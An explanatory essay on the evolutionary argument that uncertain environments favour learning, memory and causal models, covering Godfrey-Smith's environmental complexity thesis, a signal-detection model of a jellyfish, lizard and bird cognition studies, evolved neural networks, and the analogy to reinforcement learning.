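# The evolutionary argument for causal models and memory, and its use as an analogy for machine learning

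## The argument from evolution and its terms

Many animals do more than react to what is in front of them. A bee learns which flowers hold nectar, a squirrel returns to nuts it buried weeks before, and a child can work out what a lever will do before she pulls it. Biologists and philosophers often argue that natural selection spread such capacities because the world is uncertain, and animals that sense, learn, remember and reason about causes cope better with changing conditions. In machine learning, engineers build systems by adjusting them to data or experience instead of writing out each behaviour by hand. Some researchers in the field apply the same reasoning to these systems. They expect that a system trained on hard enough tasks will develop an internal model of the world and a memory, because it cannot do well without them.

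### The argument in steps

The biological version goes as follows.

1. The world varies in ways that matter to an organism. A predator is near, or it is not.
2. The right action depends on the state of the world. Fleeing saves the animal in one case and wastes energy in the other.
3. An organism that tracks the state therefore does better than one with a fixed response, meaning behaviour that is the same whatever the current state of the world.
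4. Where offspring inherit such differences, selection favours tracking.
5. Some signs mean different things in different places or generations. No inherited rule fits them all, so selection favours learning.
6. Some facts are out of sight by the time the organism has to act on them, so selection favours memory.
7. What happens next often depends on what the organism does, so selection favours a grasp of cause and effect, with which an animal can choose an action it has never tried.

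The best-known short form of this argument is the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis: "The function of cognition is to enable the agent to deal with ..." (*Naturalism and teleology*, 1996). Complexity here means variability, and a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. In *Spencer's version* (1996), Godfrey-Smith cautiously credits the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer with first building a theory of mind around such an idea. The American pragmatist John Dewey also held a version. He took the occurrence of thinking as evidence of real irregularity in nature, and *Dewey's version* (1996), another chapter of the same book, stresses the balance he saw between the stable and the unstable. Two decades later, in *Complexity revisited*, Godfrey-Smith still saw value in the thesis, but thought he had been wrong to tie it to a general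 preference for explaining what is inside organisms by what is outside them.

The claim that tracking beats a fixed response needs scrutiny. One argument for it is the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's "law of requisite variety", which Seth's *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis* connects to Godfrey-Smith's thesis. Suppose that each disturbance the world can produce leads to a different outcome unless the agent meets it with the matching response. If the agent has only one response, the outcomes will vary as much as the disturbances do. Only variety in the agent's responses can hold the outcome steady, just as a thermostat keeps a refrigerator cool through a hot afternoon by switching the motor on and off.

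Ashby's law doesn't settle whether a steady outcome justifies the resources needed for sensors and a brain. It also assumes that the agent can tell which disturbance it faces. Godfrey-Smith, in passages that Seth quotes, makes that assumption explicit. He argues that tracking is useful only when the conditions that matter to the organism vary, and that the organism can track them only if they have a stable relation to what it can observe. Formal models quantify when tracking is worthwhile. In *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, Turner, Morgan and Griffiths contrast the idea that complexity drives cognition with signal detection theory, according to which cognition exploits regularities by building in biases.

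The list above makes learning, memory and causal reasoning look like successive steps, and the animal record partly supports this. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, separates classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, from instrumental conditioning, in which it learns from the good and bad results of its own actions. Classical conditioning is very widespread; even a nematode worm with 302 neurons can do it. Researchers have reported instrumental conditioning in fewer animals, and in the survey Godfrey-Smith relies on, all of those can also learn by classical conditioning. He admits that a missing report is weak evidence of a missing ability. He expects abstraction, causal reasoning and social learning to be separate ways of going beyond instrumental conditioning, and he offers no order for them.

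### The squirrel and the kitchen robot

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), by four researchers at the AI company DeepMind, is the standard statement of the machine version of the argument. It starts from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The paper's hypothesis is that perception, memory, language and the other abilities that make up intelligence can all be seen as serving one end, collecting as much reward as possible. Its leading example is a squirrel whose reward is relief from hunger. The paper argues that, to keep hunger down, the squirrel presumably needs perception to identify good nuts, knowledge to understand them, motor control to collect them, planning to choose where to cache them, memory to find the caches again, and enough social intelligence to bluff rivals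 about where the caches are. It makes a similar argument about a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness.

In the machine learning analogy, reward replaces reproductive success, which Silver and colleagues treat as one possible reward signal among many. They also make an argument that corresponds to the step from tracking to learning. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn, so some knowledge has to be innate. But an early human might be born in the Arctic or in Africa and need to know about polar bears or lions, glaciers or savannah. When the knowledge that might be needed exceeds what one brain can hold, the brain has to learn from experience.

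Seth reads Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis as the claim that cognition arises only in complex environments, not that complexity always produces cognition. Anyone who hopes to give a machine a world model by making its training harder is relying on the second claim, which a reader can doubt while accepting Godfrey-Smith's thesis.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

"An uncertain world" covers situations that call for quite different equipment.

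Variation over time is the simplest kind. For example, it rains on some mornings and not on others, and a commuter who looks out of the window knows whether to take an umbrella. She needs only a reliable cue and two responses.

A hidden state is a fact that matters for the choice but can't be determined from the current observation alone. The same commuter, for example, might wonder at her desk whether she locked the front door. She can't find out by looking around the office, so she has to remember it from the morning or infer it from her habits.

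Unforeseen change is the hardest kind to handle. A driver who has taken the same route for years can estimate the odds of a traffic jam, but her experience gives her no way to estimate the odds that a bridge will collapse. Economists call such uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) contrasts it with what reinforcement learning researchers usually mean by an open environment, which is a series of fixed environments that do not differ dramatically. Reinforcement learning's standard formalism, the Markov decision process, starts from a given list of states, with probabilities of moving between them. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) endorses an argument by Lehman and colleagues that this formalism excludes Knightian uncertainty from the outset.

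Researchers have tried to loosen that restriction. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) lets the list of states grow as the agent meets new ones and gives each new state an uninformative starting value. The method's bound on regret, the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible performance, is competitive with the bounds for methods that never face unknown states. This result concerns learning after an unknown state has been met, so it is less applicable to an animal that may not survive the first encounter.

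Unforeseen change also weakens the evolutionary argument, because it can break the stable relation between cue and condition that tracking depends on. Machine learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" when a system operates in conditions different from those it was trained in, and the term also fits an animal outside the conditions that shaped its ancestors. Selection cannot have favoured a response to something no ancestor met; at best it favoured a general ability, such as learning, that happens to help.

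### Models, memory and Pearl's three levels

A world model is information in a system that can be used to predict what will happen next, given an action. This information may be spread across a network's parameters rather than laid out like a map. Memory is internal state that carries information from past observations into present choices. A system can have one without the other. For example, a player of noughts and crosses can predict the effect of every move without remembering earlier moves, because the board shows everything that matters.

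A causal model is a world model that gives the right predictions when something is changed from outside, as well as when it is only observed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the usual way to make this precise. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Godfrey-Smith uses an example from work on animal cognition, in which wind moves a branch and fruit falls.

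At the level of association, an animal learns how often fruit falls when the branch moves, written P(fruit | branch moves). In an invented example, the fruit is ripe on half of all days. Wind moves the branch on 80% of ripe days and 20% of unripe ones, and a moving branch drops fruit on 90% of ripe days and 10% of unripe ones. So most days when the branch moves are ripe days, and fruit falls on 74% of all days when the branch moves.

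Intervention concerns what happens if the animal shakes the branch itself, written P(fruit | do(branch moves)). Shaking does not ripen fruit. An animal that shakes the branch on days picked at random will find ripe fruit only half the time, so its chance of a meal is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%. Had it read its prospects off the wind, it would have expected 74%. The two numbers differ because ripeness goes with both wind and falling fruit. One can correct for this from observation alone, by taking the success rate separately for ripe and unripe days and weighting each by how common such days are:

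P(fruit | do(branch moves)) = Σ P(fruit | branch moves, z) P(z), with z standing for ripe or unripe.

But the correction is right only if ripeness is the only common cause. Pearl points out, in discussing an example with the same structure, that no pattern in the data could confirm or refute such an assumption. The causal knowledge has to come from outside the data.

The counterfactual level concerns whether a past outcome would have happened under a different action. For example, if the animal shook the branch and fruit fell, would it have fallen anyway? Suppose that fruit falls on 50% of the days when the animal shakes the branch and on 10% of the days when it doesn't, again with days picked at random. If shaking also works on every day when fruit would fall unaided, the probability that it would have fallen anyway is one in five. If shaking works only on days when fruit would not fall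 unaided, the probability is zero. Both cases produce the same experimental results, so choosing between them requires some knowledge of how stems break.

Pearl concludes that a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions at the lower levels, but that data from a lower level are not enough by themselves to answer questions at a higher one. The difference between association and intervention matters most for the evolutionary argument. An animal that learns only by association waits for the wind to shake the branch. An animal that learns by trial and error may shake the branch by accident and then keep doing it. An animal with a causal model can watch the wind shake the branch and then do the same on its first attempt.

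In 2018 Pearl wrote that current learning systems operated almost entirely at the level of association. He compared their slow improvement with natural selection, which gave eagles their eyes but cannot explain how people came to build telescopes within a thousand years or so. He grants, however, that AI planners gain interventional knowledge by trying out their actions. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) likewise lists multi-armed bandits, programs that try options and record the reward from each, under intervention. Pearl's complaint was chiefly about predicting the results of actions a system has not tried, which takes more than knowing the results of those it has.

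### Useful, necessary, found

Much of the writing on this subject conflates three claims about a capacity: that it is useful, that it is necessary, and that the search process finds it. Memory is useful to a squirrel if a squirrel with memory eats better than an otherwise similar squirrel without it. It is necessary if no squirrel without memory could eat as well, whatever else it did. The search process finds it if evolution in fact produces squirrels that remember. For a machine, the search process is training.

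An ability can be useful without being necessary, because there may be another way to do the job. For example, a squirrel might dig wherever it smells a nut. Seth makes the general point with an imaginary ant that Herbert Simon described. The ant crosses a beach by following one rule, which is to go right if there is a clump of sand to the left, and vice versa. Its path looks bewilderingly complex to someone who cannot see the clumps, but all of that complexity comes from the beach.

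The fact that a capacity is necessary for good performance also does not guarantee that evolution or training will find it. A lineage of forgetful squirrels may get by on a poorer diet, or die out. A training run may settle on a fixed response that earns a middling reward if every small change to it lowers the reward. But if a capacity is necessary for a certain level of performance, and a system performs at that level, we can infer that the system has the capacity without looking inside it. A selection theorem proves that any system that performs well enough on a stated family of tasks must have a certain internal structure.

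*Reward is enough* separates a claim of necessity from a claim about search. The first is that, in complex environments, any behaviour that maximises reward "must necessarily exhibit those abilities". This is weaker than it sounds because it covers only behaviour that reaches the maximum, which no real squirrel's does, and only abilities that show in behaviour. Silver and colleagues say openly that they do not address the nature of the agent, so a squirrel that finds every nut by smell exhibits much of what they would call memory.

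They call it a conjecture that learning systems will actually acquire the abilities. They give no theoretical guarantee of how much experience learning would take, and they note that one can construct environments in which it fails. But they argue that if an agent can continually adjust its behaviour to improve its reward, it must ultimately produce whatever abilities its environment repeatedly demands. I do not think that follows as it stands, because reward can keep improving by smaller and smaller amounts and level off well short of the best possible.

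The published evidence for the conjecture was thin. A reply, TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), objected that the DeepMind researchers offered no specific evidence and kept asserting their thesis because known solutions are consistent with it. That is a little harsh, since they do cite AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi by maximising wins and acquired a range of recognisable skills in the process. But Go players can see the whole state of the game and its rules never change, so success at Go is little evidence about memory or about coping with unforeseen change. AlphaZero's makers also supplied the rules it used to search ahead, so it did not have to learn that part of its world model.

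The three claims need different kinds of evidence. Comparing animals or programs that have a capacity with similar ones that lack it can show that the capacity is useful. Showing that it is necessary requires a proof, and a single system that does equally well without it would disprove necessity. Showing whether evolution or training finds the capacity requires examining the animals and networks they produced.

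## When responding to the world pays: jellyfish, lizards and evolved networks

Whether a capacity is useful is easiest to study in an animal with two possible actions and one unreliable cue. In *Adaptive plasticity* (1996), Godfrey-Smith considered such an organism, which gets imperfect information about the state of its environment. Sometimes it does best to act on that information, and sometimes it does best to ignore it and always make the same choice. He took the reliability of the cue as given and assumed that flexibility had no drawback except the harm from wrong decisions. He dropped both assumptions in the next chapter of the same book, *The signal detection model* (1996). Turner and colleagues extend this work by letting the sense organ and the animal's readiness to act evolve at the same time.

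### A jellyfish with two choices

The running example is *Aglantha digitale*, a jellyfish that escapes predators by swimming fast. Its touch receptors warn it of an attack, but they are not always accurate. Some other jellyfish cannot detect predators at all, so at some point a lineage must have started using predators' touch as a cue. The model is used to work out when a mutant that uses this cue can spread among animals that don't.

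The jellyfish that ignore the cue flee all the time, swimming briskly their whole lives. They are as safe from predators as they can be, but they waste energy whenever no predator is near. The mutant flees only when it feels a strong enough touch, so it saves energy but sometimes stays put when it should have fled.

An animal's payoff is v_h if it flees from a real predator (a hit), v_m if it stays put beside one (a miss), v_f if it flees when there is no predator (a false alarm) and v_c if it stays put when there is none. A predator is present with probability p.

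The strength of the touch follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 when no predator is near and at y when one is. The number y is the animal's discrimination, and the larger it is, the less the two curves overlap. The jellyfish flees if the touch exceeds a threshold t. A neutral threshold lies halfway between the two centres, at y/2, and the animal's bias is the difference between its actual threshold and the neutral one, x = t − y/2. Turner and colleagues call an animal with a negative x "gullible", because it flees on weak evidence, and one with a positive x "fastidious", because it needs strong evidence.

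The animal loses k per unit of y for better discrimination, whether or not the sensor helps it. Such losses are substantial in real animals. For example, a blowfly's retina uses 8% of the fly's energy.

Whenever the mutant flees, it gets what the fixed response would have got. So only the occasions on which it stays put can make a difference. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With no predator near, the mutant stays put with probability Φ(x + y/2) and gains v_c − v_f each time. With a predator near, it stays put with probability Φ(x − y/2) and loses v_h − v_m. It therefore does better than the fixed response if

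(v_c − v_f)(1 − p)·Φ(x + y/2) − (v_h − v_m)p·Φ(x − y/2) > ky.

Dividing everything by (v_h − v_m)p, which is what is at stake when a predator is near, gives a condition with only two features of the environment in it:

γ·Φ(x + y/2) − Φ(x − y/2) > κy.

Here κ = k / [(v_h − v_m)p] is the sensor's cost on the new scale, and γ = (v_c − v_f)(1 − p) / [(v_h − v_m)p] is the ratio of the stakes in the two situations.

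Turner and colleagues call γ the complexity of the environment. When γ is close to 1, the two mistakes matter about equally. When it is close to 0, a case they call a regular environment, missing a predator is nearly all that matters. γ cannot exceed 1 because they assume that an animal with a fixed response does better by always fleeing than by never fleeing.

"Complexity" here has a special meaning that does not include how many states the world can be in or how often they change. In one illustration, the payoffs are 40 for a hit, 0 for a miss, 7 for correctly staying put and 0.33 for a false alarm, and a predator is present a quarter of the time. These values give a γ of 0.5. If predators were present half the time, the animal would be as uncertain as possible about what it faces, but γ would fall to about 0.17. The model's result that complexity favours cue use therefore means that an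 animal benefits more easily from using cues when both kinds of mistake greatly reduce its payoff. It does not establish whether more changeable surroundings favour cue use.

### Why a poor sensor can be good enough

Suppose that γ is 0.5, y is 2 and the animal has no bias. Then Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(−1) is about 0.16, so the left side of the condition is 0.5 × 0.84 − 0.16, or about 0.26. Since y is 2, using the cue increases fitness as long as κ is below 0.13. With the payoffs just given and k = 1, κ is 0.1, so the mutant spreads. Its fitness is 10.87, compared with 10.25 for an animal that always flees.

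If γ is 0.1, the left side for the same unbiased animal is 0.084 − 0.159, which is negative, so the animal would do worse than the fixed response even if its sensor were no burden. If it moves its bias to −1, it flees on half of all safe occasions but misses only 2% of predators, and the left side rises to about 0.03. Using the cue is then better than the fixed response if κ is below about 0.014, roughly a tenth of the limit in the first case.

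The table adds a weaker sensor and lists the error rates.

| γ | y | x | Predators missed | False alarms | Left side | Cue use pays if κ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 0.262 | 0.131 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 27% | 27% | 0.089 | 0.074 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 12% | 50% | 0.135 | 0.112 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 16% | 16% | −0.075 | never |
| 0.1 | 2 | −1 | 2% | 50% | 0.027 | 0.014 |

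In the two rows with y at 1.2, the biased animal beats the fixed response when κ is 0.1 and the unbiased animal loses to it, although their sensors are equally bad. The biased animal does better despite making more mistakes, because most of its mistakes do little harm. When a predator is present a quarter of the time, the biased animal is wrong on about 40% of occasions, compared with 27% for the unbiased animal.

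Earlier theorists thought unreliable sensors were a serious obstacle to the first use of information, since a new sense organ is bound to be crude. Turner and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is smaller than that, provided the animal's threshold suits its circumstances. But they assume that a new mutant has a random threshold as well as a poor sensor. An animal with the better sensor, a y of 2, but a bias of +1 misses half of all predators. When γ is 0.5, it does worse than an animal with the fixed response, even if the sensor itself does not reduce fitness. A useful sensor can therefore appear and then be lost because it arose in an animal with the wrong threshold. The closer γ is to 1, the wider the range of thresholds that work, which is how complexity makes cue use more likely to evolve.

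Once organisms that use cues have spread, selection refines how they use them. In the model, their bias towards one response depends on how much more harmful one mistake is than the other, while their investment in the sensor depends on the combined harm of both mistakes. A very dangerous predator increases both the difference and the total, which may explain why some animals have excellent senses but partly disregard what they sense. For example, mosquitoes that specialise in biting humans identify human odour reliably and also have a strong tendency to attack whenever they smell it.

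The same change in the world can push two populations in opposite directions, depending on what each has already evolved. In another of the paper's illustrations, predators become deadlier and γ falls from 0.86 to 0.43. For an unbiased jellyfish with a crude sensor (y = 0.5), the left side of the inequality was 0.11 before the change and the cost was 0.01, so using the cue was worthwhile. After the change the left side is −0.14, and jellyfish that always flee replace it. An unbiased jellyfish with a y of 3 still benefits from using the cue after the change, and selection now favours an even better sensor because misses have become more harmful.

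All this assumes that the animal has a single task and does not learn, and that the probability p stays the same whatever the jellyfish do. Critics of Godfrey-Smith had already attacked the last assumption.

### Other animals as the environment

The philosopher Mark Bedau (1996) raised the point in *The Extent to which Organisms Construct their Environments*, an otherwise admiring discussion of Godfrey-Smith's book. The environmental complexity thesis explains something inside an organism, its cognition, by something outside it. Godfrey-Smith allowed that influence can also run the other way, since organisms sometimes construct their environments. But he used "construct" only for cases in which an organism alters things outside itself, as a beaver does when it builds a dam. An animal that only adjusts its own behaviour to suit its surroundings does not construct its environment in this sense.

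Bedau accepts the definition but argues that construction is almost everywhere. He imagines a simple simulated world in which agents can only move and eat. They can't sense one another, and the amount and location of the food never change, because new food instantly replaces whatever an agent eats. Even here, agents alter their environment by moving. Only one agent can occupy a site at a time, so each agent's position limits where its neighbours can go, and their positions limit where it can go. An agent's movements therefore change the conditions it will face later. Real animals also mate, compete, signal, hunt and infect one another, so when one adapts, it usually changes the world to which the others are adapting.

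He complains in particular that Godfrey-Smith's model of flexible behaviour treats the environment as fixed for all time, with each organism facing it alone. The jellyfish model does the same. If jellyfish get better at escaping, predators may go elsewhere, which lowers p, or may evolve a lighter touch, which lowers y. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that cues often come from other animals, which may evolve to hide or to advertise themselves, but they leave this out. The inequality still gives the right answer for any particular γ and κ, but these responses undermine the idea that environmental complexity comes first and cognition follows, because cognition will produce some of the complexity.

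Godfrey-Smith later changed his mind about explaining organisms' internal features by their environments. This leaves more room for Bedau's point, but it does not settle how much of the complexity animals face is of their own making.

A related challenge comes from the study of social life. In *Is the Mind an Adaptation for Coping with Environmental Complexity?* (1997), the philosopher Elliott Sober cites Nicholas Humphrey's essay on the social function of intellect and Alison Jolly's work on lemurs, two early statements of the view that primates became clever by dealing with one another. De Meester, Van Linden and colleagues explain in *Learning with lacertids* (2022) that, on this view, animals in larger groups need more advanced skills because they have more relationships to keep track of. They judge the view partly successful for primates and doubt that it is relevant to solitary species.

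Whether this counts against the environmental complexity thesis depends on whether companions are part of the environment. Bedau reports how Godfrey-Smith handled a similar case, evolutionary game theory, in which the best behaviour for each animal depends on what the others do. The others are outside any one animal, so the explanation of its behaviour appeals to its environment, but for the population as a whole the explanation is internal. That answer saves the thesis for individuals. However, if weather, predators, rivals and relatives all count as environmental complexity, very little that could challenge an animal's mind falls outside it, and the thesis explains less about why minds evolved where they did.

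### Big brains in variable climates

The claim that more variable environments produce more cognition is stronger than the thesis. Biologists can test it by comparing species, and they have two well-known hypotheses that conflict.

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains evolved because they help animals survive changing conditions, for example by letting them switch to a new food when the usual one runs out. It therefore predicts larger brains in seasonal habitats. According to the expensive brain hypothesis, a lineage can evolve a larger brain only if it takes in more energy or uses less elsewhere. In strongly seasonal habitats, food is scarce for part of the year, and an animal that cannot feed a large brain through those months may do better with a small one. This hypothesis therefore predicts smaller brains in seasonal habitats, other things being equal.

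Much of the evidence for the cognitive buffer comes from birds. De Meester and colleagues list several studies that support a link between variable climates and large brains in birds, including one from 2017 by Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero. But Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025), in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, cite the same study as finding that larger brains were equally likely to evolve in stable and in changing environments. The two descriptions are compatible if large brains often evolved first and the birds that had them later moved into variable habitats. The study's title, which refers to big brains helping birds colonise such habitats, suggests this order. Large brains would then be useful in variable climates, and the two would be correlated across living species, even though the climate did not cause large brains to evolve.

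Later work on birds complicates the prediction further. According to De Meester and colleagues, Fristoe and Botero found in 2019 that birds in harsh and variable climates have either very large or very small brains for their body size. A straight line fitted to such data could be flat, and a researcher who looked only at the line would conclude that climate makes no difference.

Findings from other animals also conflict. Seasonality is associated with smaller brains in frogs and in strepsirrhine primates, the group that includes lemurs. Chimpanzees and black-capped chickadees from more variable or harsher places tend to do better on measures of flexible behaviour, while studies of great tits and mountain chickadees have found the opposite. Brain size is also a crude measure of what an animal can do, so De Meester and colleagues tested behaviour.

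### Thirteen species of lizard

The study covered 13 species of lacertids, a family of lizards from Europe, Asia and Africa, with between 8 and 71 animals per species. Lacertids have similar bodies and habits but live in very different climates. They do not form complex social groups, so differences in social life are unlikely to distort the comparison.

Each lizard faced five tasks. The first tested inhibitory control: the lizard saw a mealworm through the wall of a transparent dish and had to reach over the top rather than keep striking at the wall. In the second, it had to remove a lid before doing the same. In the third, it had to slide open a door to escape from a box. In the fourth, an experimenter chased the lizard by tapping the base of its tail with a paintbrush, and it had 15 trials to learn which of two identical shelters was safe. In the fifth, the experimenter switched the shelters,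 and the lizard had another 15 trials to learn the new arrangement.

Every lizard in three of the species learned to reach over the wall of the dish, but only 17% of *Eremias brenchleyi* did. Across all species, only 11% of the lizards learned both the original shelter and the switch. De Meester and colleagues then compared each species' performance with the climate where it lives, including how much temperature, rainfall and vegetation greenness vary within a year.

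The researchers had predicted that species from more variable places would perform better, but they found no support for this. In the clearest result, which went against the prediction, lizards from places where greenness changes more through the year were less likely to master the transparent dish and were slower at it. They also tended to do worse with the lid, although the statistical intervals for that result include zero. The interval for flexible learning, meaning success both before and after the switch, also includes zero, but the paper's summary treats lower flexibility in variable places as a finding. Variability had no detectable connection with performance in the escape box or in learning the first shelter.

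The negative trend is weak evidence. Comparing 12 measures of performance with 3 measures of variability gives 36 estimates, and chance alone would push about two of them past the usual 5% threshold on average. Only two were clearly past it, and both came from the same task. *Eremias brenchleyi*, which comes from the most variable habitat in the sample, also performed worst or joint worst on several tasks, and with only 13 species, one such case could account for much of the trend. The failure of the positive prediction is easier to accept because none of the results favoured it.

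De Meester and colleagues favour an explanation in terms of energy, but they also mention another. Most lacertids become inactive in cold winters or extreme heat, so they don't need clever behaviour to get through those periods. Migrating birds and hibernating mammals avoid harsh seasons in a similar way, and they also often have relatively small brains.

In a commentary on the study in *Digest*, Ashton and Baeckens (2023) concluded that "stochastic" environments can hamper the evolution of cognition. That goes beyond the study, which measured how much conditions vary within a year. By that measure, a place where the rains arrive in the same week every year can score as high as one where they are unpredictable. Inherited habits can handle a regular dry season, so unpredictable rain would be a better test of whether uncertainty selects for learning.

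Bacteria offer the thesis some support. According to *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* (2017), microbiologists accept that bacteria whose genomes encode more signalling proteins live in more complex surroundings. The paper warns that the number of these proteins is not always a reliable guide to how complex their behaviour is. The link between an organism's sensing machinery and its surroundings may be closer in a bacterium, which cannot survive the winter on stored fat, but protein counts measure cognition no more directly than brain volumes do.

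### Evolved networks and the price of size

A simulation can isolate the effect of a variable climate, while comparisons between living species can't separate it from everything else that differs between habitats. Heesom-Green and colleagues evolved artificial neural networks in worlds that differed only in the number of seasons, first with no penalty for larger networks and then with one.

Each network controlled an agent on a 20 by 20 grid that held 10 edible and 10 poisonous items, distinguished by colour. The agent saw the colours in a 9 by 9 window around it and could move in four directions or eat. Eating food earned a point and eating poison lost one. An episode lasted 100 steps, divided equally among one, two, three or four seasons, and each season had its own colours for food and poison.

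The researchers evolved populations of 150 agents for 400 generations. In each generation, every agent practised for 1,000 episodes, adjusting its network by reinforcement learning, and was then scored on 100 more. The best 15 agents became the parents of the next generation, which inherited their networks' layout and starting values, with mutations, but nothing the parents had learned. The researchers ran this process 20 times for each number of seasons, with and without the penalty for size.

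The starting network had 254 parts, counting its connections and all nodes except the inputs. Every agent lost a little energy at each step, for a total of one point per episode. In the runs that penalized network size, this loss was proportional to the number of parts, so an agent with a network twice the starting size lost two points per episode and had to find one more edible item to make up the difference.

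Without the cost, the evolved networks grew in all four worlds, and the number of seasons made no significant difference to their size. With the cost, networks tended to be smaller in worlds with more seasons (the rank correlation was about −0.43, where −1 would mean that size always fell as seasons were added). Networks from the four-season world were significantly smaller than those from the worlds with one or two seasons. They grew at first, then began to shrink after about generation 150.

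Agents also gathered less food when there were more seasons. Heesom-Green and colleagues use this to link the two results. They argue that seasons made foraging harder, so agents took in less energy and could not sustain large networks. They estimate this indirect effect at −102 parts, but this is the sum of the estimates for the worlds with two, three and four seasons. For the four-season world alone, the effect is a loss of about 52 parts, or a fifth of the starting network. They conclude that the results support the expensive brain hypothesis over the cognitive buffer hypothesis within this task, but warn that results from such simplified worlds may not apply to real brains.

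The seasons posed a much easier problem than the word suggests, which is reason for even more caution about what the experiment tested. As Heesom-Green and colleagues describe the set-up, four of the eight colours were edible and four poisonous for the whole of a run, so an agent could choose correctly in every season without knowing which season it was. More seasons meant more colours to tell apart and less practice with each. Of the kinds of uncertainty described earlier, this is variation over time with a reliable cue, and it involved no hidden state and nothing unforeseen.

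The networks were also feedforward, meaning they had no loops to carry information from one step to the next, so the agents could not remember anything within an episode. The seasons always came in the same order, so an agent with memory might have learned that order and prepared for the next change. The cognitive buffer hypothesis is about animals that use what they know to get through a change, and neither the task nor the networks gave the agents much opportunity to do that. Heesom-Green and colleagues say they are now testing networks with recurrent connections, which allow memory.

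Extra size was also of little use to these agents. In all four worlds, networks penalised for their size ended up smaller than those that weren't, and gathered about as much food. Networks without the penalty probably grew in large part because mutation often added nodes and never deleted them directly. Even in a changing world, selection has no tendency to favour a larger network if it brings in no more food.

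The simulation also fits the expensive brain hypothesis only loosely. An animal that cannot feed its brain may starve, but these agents could not, because their energy had no effect on how long they lived, and each additional connection took as many points from a poor forager as from a good one. So the simulation penalizes larger brains, but an agent's food intake doesn't limit how large its brain can be. More likely, additional connections brought in less food in the four-season world, while the penalty for each stayed the same.

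The experiment clearly shows that the effect of a variable environment can depend on whether size is penalized. The same four worlds produced no trend when size carried no penalty and a downward trend when it did. Predicting that a harder or more varied world will lead to a more elaborate mind therefore requires specifying the penalty for that elaboration.

### What a trained network pays

It is not obvious what in ordinary machine learning corresponds to the energy an animal uses to run its nervous system. Engineers usually decide on the size of a network before they train it. Training then adjusts the strength of its connections according to how much each adjustment improves performance, with no penalty for using a connection that already exists. The developer pays for the electricity, which affects which networks people choose to build but does not normally enter into the score that training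 improves. A blowfly's retina, by contrast, uses energy throughout the fly's life, and that energy comes from the same supply as the energy for everything else the fly does.

Machine learning has partial equivalents of the energy an animal diverts to its sensors. Many training methods include weight decay, a small penalty on strong connections that causes those that contribute nothing to fade. Designers can also penalize network size explicitly. Heesom-Green and colleagues did this, and recommend it for producing efficient controllers for robots that run on limited energy. The closest match may be the network's fixed size. Turner and colleagues define k as what an animal loses by diverting energy to its sensors from other uses. There is a similar trade-off in a network that is too small for all its tasks, because connections it uses for one task are harder to use for another. In a very large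 network, that pressure will often be slight.

For any given sensor, the best bias is x = ln γ / y, and at that bias the left side of the jellyfish condition is always greater than zero. So if the penalty κ is zero, some way of using a cue always beats ignoring it, however poor the cue and however lopsided the stakes. This makes the case for tracking the world look stronger for machines than for animals, but the advantage may be far too small to matter. With γ at 0.1 and y at 0.5, even the best use of the cue gains less than one ten-millionth of what is at stake when a predator is near. Selection in a finite population would not distinguish a difference that small from luck, and neither would a training run that estimates progress from noisy samples.

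## When learning beats a fixed response: fruit flies and transformers

A jellyfish flees at a touch without having to learn what the touch means, because selection among its ancestors fixed the response. An animal that learns has to work out from its own experience which response goes with which sign. This takes time and involves mistakes, so explaining why animals respond to the world does not explain why they learn about it. According to *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994), the behavioural ecologist David Stephens concluded in 1991 that learning is an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within a generation.

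### Ten meals in the life of an insect

An invented example shows why both conditions matter. An insect eats ten meals in its life, each time choosing between a red plant and a blue one. One is nutritious and earns 1 point, and the other earns nothing. An insect with a fixed response inherits a taste for red. A learner guesses at its first meal and then picks whichever plant was nutritious last time, but it loses half a point over its life to the extra nervous tissue it needs.

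| | Every generation faces the same conditions | Conditions differ between generations |
|---|---|---|
| Steady within a lifetime | Red is always nutritious. Fixed response 10, learner 9 | A coin toss at birth decides which plant is nutritious for life. Fixed response 5 on average, learner 9 |
| Changing from meal to meal | Red is nutritious at a random 80% of meals. Fixed response 8, learner 6.1 | A coin toss before each meal decides. Fixed response 5, learner 4.5 |

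The learner beats the fixed response only when the coin is flipped once per lifetime. When red is always nutritious, the learner wastes a guess on something the fixed response already has right. When the coin is flipped before every meal, the last meal carries no information about the next one. In the 80% case, experience carries some information, but the inherited taste already contains it. A learner that kept a tally of all its meals would do better than 6.1, but no better than 8.

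When the coin is tossed at birth, the average of 5 points overstates how well a fixed response does. A lineage with a taste for red can get 10 points in one generation and none in the next, and an insect with no points leaves no offspring. But within any single generation, the insects that inherited the right taste score 10 points and the learners score 9. Learning can spread despite this disadvantage. In one simulation from *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, conditions changed every generation and each individual experienced only one set of them. The populations evolved flexibility even though it was a disadvantage within each set of conditions.

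The advantage of learning also depends on lifespan. If the insect eats only two meals, the learner and the fixed response tie at 1 point each, because the learner has no time to benefit from what it learned. *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects* concludes that an animal should learn early and then largely stop if conditions hold steady for life, since further sampling soon adds little. If conditions change during its life, it should give more weight to recent experience and stay ready to overwrite what it learned when young.

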